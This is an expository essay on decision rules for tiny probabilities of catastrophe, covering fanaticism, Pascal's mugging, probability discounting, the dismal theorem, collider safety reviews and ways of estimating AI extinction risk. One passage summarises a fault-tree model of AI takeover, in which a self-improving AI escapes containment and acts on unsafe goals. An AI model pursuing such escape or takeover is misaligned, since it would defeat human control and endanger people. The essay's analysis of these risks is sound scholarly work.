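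This leads to what Wilkinson calls the Indology objection. Suppose the donor rejects fanaticism, and her uncertainty is about how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. She must choose the gamble, because it stochastically dominates the sure option. But she could spend years on archaeology and learn the true figure, and she already knows that, whatever she found, she would then go back to preferring the sure option. It seems irrational for her to choose the gamble now when she is certain that she would reject it with more information.

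We can keep remote events out of the decision by adopting Separability, the principle that if X is better than Y, it stays better when we add the same far-off events to both. Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies depends on an idea of this kind. Russell shows that Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance if the number of happy lives is all that matters. Suppose we toss a coin until it lands heads, and let w be 2 lives if this takes one toss, doubling with each further toss needed. We then toss one extra coin.

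| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery W | w | w |
| Lottery X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Lottery Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2w | 2w |

W gives a half chance of 2 lives, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on. X and Y each give a half chance of 1, a quarter chance of 3, an eighth chance of 7, and so on, so W stochastically dominates both. By Separability, W here together with W in a distant galaxy is better than X here and Y there. But however the coins land, both combinations produce exactly twice as many lives as a single W, so neither can be better.

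Russell concludes that the general principles behind these arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism. More restricted versions of the principles still support it, and he says he does not know whether fanaticism is true. His assessment seems right. Wilkinson shows that rejecting fanaticism has surprising drawbacks, but a fanatic also has to give up the simple idea that remote events never matter.

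Fanaticism also leads back to Pascal's original wager, which finite stakes were supposed to avoid. Suppose someone would exchange any sure number of happy years for a small chance of some larger finite number. An infinite number of years is better still, so Beckstead and Thomas infer that she should also prefer that small chance of eternal life to any sure finite number of years. The same reasoning applies to any chance above zero.

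### A ceiling on value

The devil's trades stop being attractive if utility has an upper limit. In expected value theory, Beckstead and Thomas show, fanaticism is true exactly when value has no limit. To see how a limit works for losses, suppose a government measures the badness of N deaths as

N / (N + 10 billion)

Ten billion deaths have a badness score of one half, a thousand deaths have a score of about 10^−7, and no number of deaths scores more than 1. If the probability of the catastrophe is one in 10^15, even the worst catastrophe adds at most 10^−15 to the expected badness. That is far less than the score for a thousand deaths, so the government should never impose the ban. If the probability is one in a million, the government should impose the ban if the catastrophe would kill more than about 1.1 billion people.

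The ceiling of ten billion was arbitrary. If it were 10^20 instead, a one in 10^15 chance of a catastrophe with slightly more than 10^18 deaths would justify the ban. Anyone who wants a ceiling to settle the matter needs an independent reason to set it at a particular level, and it is hard to think of one.

A ceiling also makes the government seek risk when the losses are very large. On the first scale, 100 billion certain deaths score 0.91, while a 90 percent chance of 10^15 deaths scores 0.90. A government using this scale would therefore have to choose the 90 percent chance of killing ten thousand times as many people. For this reason, a ceiling on losses seems much less plausible than a ceiling on the value of, for example, extra years in one person's life.

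Remote events can also change the decision. Suppose p is one in a million and the catastrophe would kill 1.05 billion people, which is slightly too few to justify the ban. Then astronomers find the ruins of a civilisation that lost 100 billion people. On this scale, the ban's 1,000 deaths now add about 8.3 × 10^−10 to the total badness of the universe, while the catastrophe is expected to add about 8.6 × 10^−10. The government should now impose the ban because of deaths it could never have prevented. Beckstead and Thomas describe a more extreme case, in which a timid person refuses a trillion times as many new lives at a trillion times the probability because of what might exist in another galaxy.

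A ceiling on value also does not rule out every strange bet on a tiny probability. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite exclude the possibility that the past was secretly terrible. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling and nothing anyone does makes much difference. So it may be better to help a few people in the very unlikely event that the past was terrible than to help everyone in the likely event that it was good.

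If someone is only fairly confident that value has a ceiling and weighs moral theories by expected value, a theory without a ceiling will determine her choices even if she gives it little credence. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that can either search a room on the left, with a 50 percent chance of finding four people, or rescue one collapsed person on the right. A utilitarian theory, to which the robot gives 99 percent credence, scores left at −1 and right at −2. A theory of strict duties, with 1 percent credence, scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted totals are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right, even though the theory it considers 99 percent likely favors left. Szabo and colleagues suggest using the weighted median of the scores instead, which would send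 the robot left.

### Ignoring small chances

An older proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter. The Comte de Buffon, a French naturalist, later set the limit at one in 10,000. This was roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within the next day, and healthy men of that age do not worry about it. The Marquis de Condorcet used a similar argument to get one in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who also defended Pascal's wager against the coin toss, puts his own limit near one in two quadrillion. He would refuse to give Bostrom's mugger his wallet, but he would still have to take a chance of one in 10^15 seriously.

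Monton's reason for ignoring very small probabilities is that we live only once. Maximizing expected value does well over a very long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to average out a gamble with odds of one in a quadrillion. Wilkinson replies that this is less convincing for moral decisions, where many people's choices together determine how the world goes. Nicholas Smith argues instead that nobody can measure probabilities with perfect precision, so a reasonable rule must allow some margin of error around zero. Wilkinson answers that the cutoff for ignoring a chance would then need a margin too. If we may ignore chances below some small number, we may also ignore chances below twice that number, then three times, and eventually every chance.

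A rule that ignores any single outcome below a probability limit also gives different results depending on how finely outcomes are described. Suppose the limit is one in 100,000, and there is a 1 percent chance that some altered bacterium causes a plague. If biologists list 10,000 possible strains, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a plague, a government following the rule would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and setting aside only the extreme ends, except to break ties, so the 10,000 possible plagues count together.

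Their repair creates an abrupt change at a probability of one in 100,000. Just below that limit, no number of possible deaths can justify sacrificing one life for certain, while just above it, a large enough number can justify any sacrifice. Few people would want a decision about a plague to depend on whether its probability was 0.99 or 1.01 in 100,000.

Even when each member of a group takes a risk well below the limit for ignoring it, the combined risk can still be large enough to matter. If 10,000 laboratories each run an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 percent. Because each laboratory ignores its own contribution, none acts to prevent a disaster.

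The philosopher Petra Kosonen has found a related problem for one person choosing over time. Suppose a leak has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, and a plague has a one-in-1,000 chance of following it. The plague's overall probability is one in a million, so an official who ignores probabilities below one in 100,000 will sell her stock of vaccine cheaply. If the leak happens, the plague's probability rises to one in 1,000, and she will pay a great deal to buy the vaccine back. Kosonen shows in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* how others can exploit people who discount small probabilities. According to a *Summary* of her working paper on the value of the far future, she also argues that discounting protects us from Pascal's mugging but does not undermine the case for giving priority to the far future.

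### Leaving the choice open

Perhaps a rational person may either pay the mugger or refuse. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) proposes that an act is irrational only if some other act stochastically dominates it. Without background uncertainty, this rule is very permissive. A government could rationally refuse to sacrifice one life even to remove a 50 percent chance of a billion deaths, because refusing gives a better chance that nobody dies.

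Tarsney uses background uncertainty to make the rule stricter. He gives the example of a saver who wants to be rich at 65 and is choosing a fund for part of her money. Her final wealth also depends on assets that this choice does not affect, and she should count her uncertainty about them. Similarly, someone who cares about the total value of the world does not know how much value it already contains. This uncertainty can make an ordinary option required when it has the higher expected value, by the same mechanism that Wilkinson uses.

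Under Wilkinson's condition, wide enough background uncertainty makes the research ban compulsory against a sufficiently large catastrophe. At a 1 percent chance, a width of 100,000 lives is enough, and at one in a million, a billion lives is enough. Anyone who thinks about the whole universe is probably uncertain by more than a billion lives. At one in 10^15, the width rises to 10^18 lives, so there is more room to decline the ban. This gradual threshold is more attractive than Buffon's fixed limit because with it, we can explain why we should take ordinary risks seriously without having to obey every mugger.

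The probability below which gambles stop being compulsory may still be lower than Tarsney would like. Wilkinson reports Tarsney's view that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets makes many gambles compulsory at odds of one in a billion, and probably at much lower odds. Tarsney's rule also leads to the strange demand for research on the Indus Valley. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Tarsney concludes that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their full generality.

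### Doubting larger claims more

Bostrom's Pascal may be mistaken to settle on a probability before he hears how much the mugger will promise. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a correction in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, which the encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging* cites. If one person holds the fate of N people, only about one person in N can be in that position. Anyone's claim to be in it should therefore start with a probability of roughly 1/N.

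With that starting point, N cancels out. A threat to 10^18 people has a probability of 10^−18, so the expected loss is one life. The result is the same for a threat to 10^30 people, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. To justify losing 1,000 lives to the ban, an advocate would need evidence about 1,000 times more likely if her claim is true than if it is false, whatever the size of the catastrophe. This is the most promising answer to the mugger because it requires no ceiling on value or limit on probability.

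Yudkowsky objects that the starting probability can be too low for any evidence to overcome. Suppose the mugger threatens 10^100 people, and the probability that he is telling the truth starts at 10^−100. He then tears open the sky. Even if the sky tearing open is 10^18 times more likely when he is telling the truth, the probability rises only to about 10^−82. Pascal would still have to disbelieve him, which seems dogmatic.

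For disasters that threaten only people now alive, the penalty is modest. It starts at about one in eight billion, and ordinary evidence can overcome it, as it does when we believe that a few people control nuclear weapons. For claims about 10^23 future people, the penalty is much heavier, and it is less clear that anyone should apply it in full. A laboratory's influence over the future depends on biology and history that we can investigate, whereas the mugger offers only his word.

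### The dismal theorem

Economists came to the same problem through the study of climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem. He assumed constant relative risk aversion, which means that when consumption is C, the value of a little more consumption is C^−γ. The larger γ (gamma) is, the faster extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 2, someone living on a tenth of today's consumption values an extra dollar 100 times as much as we do, and someone living on a thousandth values it a million times as much.

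Suppose people today can buy one sure extra unit of consumption for the future. They should be willing to pay

β × E[C^−γ]

where β is a discount for time and E means the average over every possible level of future consumption, weighted by probability. The result depends on whether disasters become improbable faster than the value of an extra unit rises. In this illustration γ is 2 and β is left out. A thin-tailed distribution is one in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls very fast, and a fat-tailed one is one in which it falls slowly.

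| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: contribution | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 10^−4 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 10^4 | 10^−7 | 0.001 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.6 |
| 1/1,000 | 10^6 | 10^−12 | 10^−6 | 1 in 81,000 | 12 |
| 1/10,000 | 10^8 | 10^−19 | 10^−11 | 1 in 256,000 | 391 |

The thin-tailed contributions add up to about 0.011. The fat-tailed contributions keep growing, so their sum has no limit and willingness to pay is unlimited, even though the chance of any disaster in the table is only about one in 1,000.

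Weitzman expects a fat tail because we know so little. If the logarithm of future consumption followed a normal curve of known width, the tail would be thin. But we have to estimate the width from limited data, and averaging over the widths that fit the data gives Student's t-distribution, which has a fat tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it as thin as the normal curve's. An economist could therefore reach an infinite answer without assuming a mugger, an infinite reward or an extravagant claim about future generations.

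William Nordhaus, another economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The result depends heavily on the assumption about utility near zero consumption. If γ is greater than 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so people would pay any amount to avoid the slightest chance of losing everything, which nobody does in practice. The assumption about γ may describe how people make trade-offs at ordinary incomes, but economists have little evidence that it holds for someone with a ten-thousandth of today's consumption.

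In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck put a finite cap on the value of an extra unit of consumption. Willingness to pay to avoid a catastrophe is then finite, and under some assumptions a thin-tailed distribution can justify spending as much as a fat-tailed one. He also noted that other possible catastrophes, such as nuclear terrorism and pandemics, compete for the same money, so a society cannot spend an unlimited amount on each.

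Antony Millner reviewed the dispute in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013). He thought that economists could answer the complaints about fat tails by extending Weitzman's model, but that the complaints about the utility function were sound. Economists therefore still face the ethical question of how bad a catastrophe would be, which they cannot answer with data on ordinary spending.

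The infinite result also applies only to the value of the first small amount of guaranteed consumption. If people could secure a hundredth of today's consumption whatever happened, then with γ equal to 2, an extra unit could never be worth more than 10,000 times what it is worth now, and the average would be finite.

The value of a statistical life provides another bound. It is the amount people pay to avoid a small risk of death, divided by that risk, and US agencies set it at about $10 million. Someone with this value would pay about $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, so she does not treat her own death as an infinite loss. At that value, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion in total. Removing a one-in-10^15 chance that they all die is then worth $3.40, and removing a one-in-a-million chance is worth $3.4 billion.

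Weitzman had considered a bound of this kind. He answered that the relevant figure is the value of something like a whole civilisation, which nobody knows, so the result would be finite but depend heavily on a guess. He was right that the bound leaves out future generations. It also becomes unreliable at high probabilities, because economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about very small risks. At 1 percent the calculation gives $34 trillion, around a year of US output, and at 10 percent a sum the country could not pay. Still, the bound is good evidence that tiny risks to people now alive do not justify unlimited spending.

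### What each rule implies for the ban

The table below applies the rules to the ban that is certain to cause 1,000 deaths. Each column gives the probability of catastrophe that the ban would remove, and each entry gives the approximate number of deaths above which the government should impose it. The ceiling is the one based on 10 billion, and the cut-off is one in 100,000. For Tarsney's rule, the entry instead gives the background uncertainty, in lives, that would make the ban compulsory if the catastrophe were large enough. The rules mostly agree at 1 percent and 10 percent, so the dispute about fanaticism matters mainly to people who have reason to think the probability is far lower.

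| Rule | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in a million | 1 percent | 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, no ceiling | 10^18 | 1 billion | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected utility with a ceiling | never | 1.1 billion | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Ignore chances below the cut-off | never | never | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Tarsney's rule | uncertainty of 10^18 | uncertainty of 1 billion | uncertainty of 100,000 | uncertainty of 10,000 |
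| Starting probability of 1/N | 10^18, with 1,000-to-1 evidence | 1 billion, with 1,000-to-1 evidence | 100,000, with 1,000-to-1 evidence | 10,000, with roughly 1,000-to-1 evidence |
| Constant relative risk aversion (γ above 1), no floor | any chance of zero consumption | any chance of zero consumption | any chance of zero consumption | any chance of zero consumption |
| Value of a statistical life, Americans only | never | never | 100,000 | 10,000 |

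## How the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe is estimated

The case for the research ban depends heavily on whether the chance of a catastrophe is closer to 1 percent or to one in 10^15. Nobody can estimate that chance by counting past cases, because the catastrophe has never happened.

### What the number means

Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of past fires. No such records exist for human extinction, so its probability is usually a credence, which is how strongly someone believes that the event will happen. Bets can measure credences in ordinary events. For example, someone who would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow has a credence of 10 percent in rain. Nobody would be left to collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so we can instead ask a person whether she finds extinction this century more or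 less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn with one red ball in a hundred. We then change the number of red balls until she finds the two equally likely.

A credence can be precise even when little evidence supports it. Weather forecasters can check whether they are well calibrated by seeing whether it rains on about a tenth of the days to which they gave a 10 percent chance of rain. Nobody will ever have such a record for extinctions, so we have to judge an estimate by how it was made. The most careful estimates come from physics.

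### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley whether the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Air is mostly nitrogen, so if the energy released heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction could spread around the world. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), J. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to Chicago to consult his superior, Arthur Compton, and the two concluded they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe meanwhile worked on the problem. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

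The calculation compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which electrons in that air radiate energy away as X-rays. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated it from the size of the nuclei. By their estimate, the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature, although the margin shrank as the air got hotter. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the fusion rate and found that it was lower than the three men had assumed.

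Bethe (1946) offered the public a second argument. The air around a bomb reaches about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees, and even there the main reactions take millions of years. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' figures for the inside of a star also come from theory. He wanted a new calculation before anyone tested an improved bomb.

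Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that nobody could derive a risk estimate from the 1946 report. Konopinski and his colleagues recommended further work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. A famous figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of disaster had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. (Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.) Bethe said that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent suspects that Compton did give Buck the figure, since he never corrected her. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three in a million chance amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting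 future generations.

### The collider reviews

In 1999 the director of Brookhaven National Laboratory asked four physicists to examine disaster scenarios for its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three of them in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The collider might make a black hole. It might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Or it might make a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself.

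For the second scenario, the physicists could use a natural experiment. Over the history of the universe, cosmic rays have collided about 10^47 times at energies comparable to RHIC's in the region that could have affected us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. None of the natural collisions destroyed space, so they put the chance that RHIC would do so below 2 × 10^11 / 10^47, or 2 × 10^−36.

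The risk from strangelets was harder to assess. The Moon has survived about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei, but at lower energies than RHIC's, and a strangelet made by a cosmic ray might be moving too fast to survive in lunar rock. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz argued that strangelets made in space would end up inside new stars and blow them apart. From the number of exploding stars astronomers see, they derived an upper limit of 2 × 10^−8 on the probability of disaster over ten years of running RHIC. This argument fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory. They thought each of the four conditions for a disaster was unlikely: strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last, the lumps would have to carry negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them.

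Kent objected to how the physicists described their upper limits on the risk from RHIC, though he did not claim that the collider was dangerous. With six billion people alive, a 2 × 10^−8 chance of killing everyone means an expected loss of 120 lives, and the panel's most cautious limit, 10^−5, corresponds to an expected loss of 60,000. He doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The true risk could be zero, since an upper limit only rules out higher values. But he argued that if scientists offer only the limit as reassurance, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were that high.

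Some of the original reassurances were plainly mistaken. Dar and his colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their limit on the risk of catastrophe was 2 × 10^−8 per ten-year run, and 500 million years is 50 million such runs. Since 50 million × 2 × 10^−8 = 1, their limit allows a high chance of destroying the Earth in that time. The Brookhaven panel at first said that limits as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised the phrase, they removed it, and in their revised paper they declined to say what limit would be acceptable. Kent complains that Brookhaven had already obtained permission, partly based on the first version, and as far as he knew did not try to obtain it again.

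Kent also proposed a standard based on British radiation rules, which do not accept a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Six billion people is roughly a billion times as many, so a consistent limit for killing everyone is about 10^−15 per year. Counting 10^17 future lives as well lowers the limit to 10^−22. Kent partly accepts the objection that physics has benefits, and might even lead to a discovery that saves many lives, but he points out that benefits can only justify a risk, not make it negligible. Anyone who counts lives equally will find it hard to reject his calculation of 120 lives. However, no physicist can be sure enough of her own reasoning to establish that a risk is below 10^−15.

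### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this difficulty into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety calculation supplies only P(X|A). Suppose it gives one in a billion, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000 if it is:

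10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−4 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−7

The total is about a hundred times the calculated risk, and almost all of it comes from the second term, the probability that the calculation is flawed and a catastrophe occurs. If the physicists refined their calculation until it gave 10^−12, the total would still be about 10^−7. In the example that Ord and colleagues use, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in 1,000, and the total rises to about 10^−6.

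A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite a model-based estimate that medical journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if readers checked every journal as closely as they check the leading ones. Dar's strangelet paper has about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake somewhere.

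Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the physical theory of his time did not include radioactive heating. In 1954 weapons designers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had ruled out igniting the atmosphere, expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction of one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric.

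The arguments that colliders were safe turned out to have flaws too. Five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety. Even if planets were often destroyed, anyone able to ask the question would be living on one that had survived. They corrected for this and still got a risk below 10^−12 per year. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* reports that advances in string theory later undermined one panel member's reasons for thinking that colliders could not make black holes.

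The hardest term to estimate is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the second term, which is the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, must then be below 1.5 × 10^−7. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent, which they thought would be a bold assumption to make without an argument. However, a flawed safety argument often has a true conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in a safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), but the collider looked no more dangerous once they had repaired the argument. The formula is therefore much better at showing that an estimate of 10^−9 is overconfident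 than at supplying a better estimate.

Additional arguments help if they are independent of the first. Giddings and Mangano gave three reasons not to fear black holes at the LHC. Black holes should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth. If they are both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter or they would already have destroyed stars that we can still see. Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That can only be P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The total probability could be that low only if the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw were also below 10^−40, and nobody reasons reliably enough for that.

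Critics worried that this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since no one can prove that doing so is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a catastrophe. A collider disaster is different because it has a proposed mechanism.

The correction makes little difference to an estimate of 10 percent, but it lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 99 percent probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. If there is a 20 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 81 percent.

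### Pathways and base rates

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* holds up the wartime physicists as a model for people who warn about AI, because they had a frightening hypothesis and did the physics to check it. This is a reasonable request, but Bethe could compare two rates of energy flow using a theory that experiments had already confirmed. No one has a comparable theory of when an AI system will escape human control.

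Without a theory, one can still break the catastrophe into steps. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, do this with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show which combinations of failures would cause an accident at, for example, a nuclear plant. Their catastrophe starts with an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Six conditions must all hold:

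- Such self-improvement is possible.
- Someone builds an AI that can start it.
- Attempts to contain the AI fail.
- Its designers fail to give it safe goals.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum leave the probabilities out because many are highly uncertain. If each of the six conditions has a 50 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5^6, or 1.6 percent. At 80 percent each it is 26 percent, and at 90 percent it is 53 percent. People who disagree only mildly about each step can therefore be far apart on the total. The tree also covers only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, and any others would add to the total. It is mainly useful for showing people which step they disagree about.

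Another method is to start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened. This works fairly well for asteroids. Kent cites a chance of 10^−8 per year for an impact by one 10 kilometres across. For AI, it is hard to decide what counts as similar. A rule due to Pierre-Simon Laplace gives an event that has not occurred in n trials a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next. If the trials are the roughly 70 years since AI research began, the chance of a catastrophe next year is 1/72, or 1.4 percent. If they are a thousand major inventions, none of which wiped out humanity, the chance that AI will do so is about 0.1 percent. Neither estimate accounts for what today's AI systems can do.

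### Asking people

Most published figures for AI come from asking people. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One group of them gave the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Their median answer was 5 percent. Another group answered the same question about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median was 10 percent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the probability of it doing so can't be higher than the probability for AI as a whole. The difference in wording apparently doubled the median. Individual answers also varied widely. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent.

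Organizers of forecasting tournaments try to improve on surveys by recruiting people with good forecasting records and having them argue. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters, whose forecasts of short-term events had been unusually accurate, and 80 experts on various risks. They spent months trying to persuade one another.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | AI experts (median) |
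|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

The superforecasters and the experts finished almost as far apart as they had started. The superforecasters earned their records on elections and wars, so those records may be only a weak reason to trust them more on AI. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is slight evidence in the experts' favour on the speed of progress, and much weaker evidence about whether the resulting systems will kill anyone.

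The format of the question can affect an estimate even more than the choice of respondent. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for odds of "one in" some number and gave examples of rare events for comparison, the median was about one in 15 million. Such answers are poor evidence about the risk of extinction, and they suggest that many people have no settled estimate of it.

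Developers and their advisers may know more about the systems, but they also have interests in the matter. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes less severe than extinction. Paul Christiano's September figures for a loss of control are more informative because he named the event and the dates. His 4 percent for one year and 15 percent for three imply an average chance of about 6 percent a year in the second and third years if control is not lost in the first, so he expects the danger to grow. Some other percentages are assumptions made for a scenario rather than estimates, such as the 75 percent chance of catastrophe in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

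### Whether to use such numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. In their view, past frequencies can't supply an estimate because nothing in the past is similar enough to AI, and no one has a theory from which to deduce one. The remaining method is personal judgment, and they regard the resulting estimates as guesses expressed as numbers.

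Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can check a forecaster's skill at predicting rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 possible disasters a 1 percent chance and another gives each a 0.1 percent chance. The first expects one disaster and the second expects 0.1, so if none happens, the outcome is consistent with both forecasts. Telling the forecasters apart would take several hundred forecasts, and we have no such collection for extinction-scale disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason. They prefer policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible.

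The usual reply is that a government can't avoid the question by declining to answer it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the case with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. The engineers had no large statistical trials to cite, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting. In the running example, the gain is 10 and the loss is 1,000, so the break-even probability of catastrophe is about 1 percent. A government that maximizes expected utility and permits the launch is treating the probability as lower than that, even if its officials refuse to discuss probabilities.

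The reply is correct, but the government's choice implies only that p is below 1 percent, and only if the assumed stakes and decision rule are right. The reply does not make a survey median any more reliable. Some decisions also don't require an estimate. Better security at AI laboratories would be worth paying for to prevent ordinary theft, whatever the chance of extinction. But a long halt to AI development would be very costly if the danger were negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to avoid such a measure, which is good policy only if the danger is small.

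### A range instead of a number

Someone who finds 3 percent too exact can use a range, called an imprecise probability, that includes every value she considers reasonable. For example, she might think the chance of catastrophe from launching is between 0.1 and 10 percent.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected utility of launching | Expected utility of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99 | 0 |
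| 1% | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91 | 0 |

Launching is better than refraining if the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, the bottom of the range, and worse if it is 10 percent, the top. The result for a middle value depends on which average is used. The ordinary average of the two is 5.05 percent, which makes launching worth about −41. The geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1 percent, which makes launching and refraining almost equally good.

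She could instead keep the whole range and reject an act only if some other act is better at every value in the range. This permits both launching and refraining. A more cautious rule is to choose the act with the higher minimum expected utility. The minimum is −91 for launching and 0 for refraining, so she should refrain. This rule differs from maximin, which ranks acts by their worst outcomes and ignores probabilities. A compromise is to give each act's lowest expected utility a weight of w and its highest a weight of 1 − w. Launching then wins only if w × (−91) + (1 − w) × 8.99 is above zero, which requires w to be below about 9 percent.

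The cautious rule reflects ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated it with an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Offered $100 for correctly guessing the color of a drawn ball, many people choose red over black, but "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first suggests that red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite, since yellow wins under either option. The cautious rule explains both choices by comparing the lowest expected winnings. Since the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds, these are $33 for red and nothing for black, but $67 for "black or yellow" and $33 for "red or yellow".

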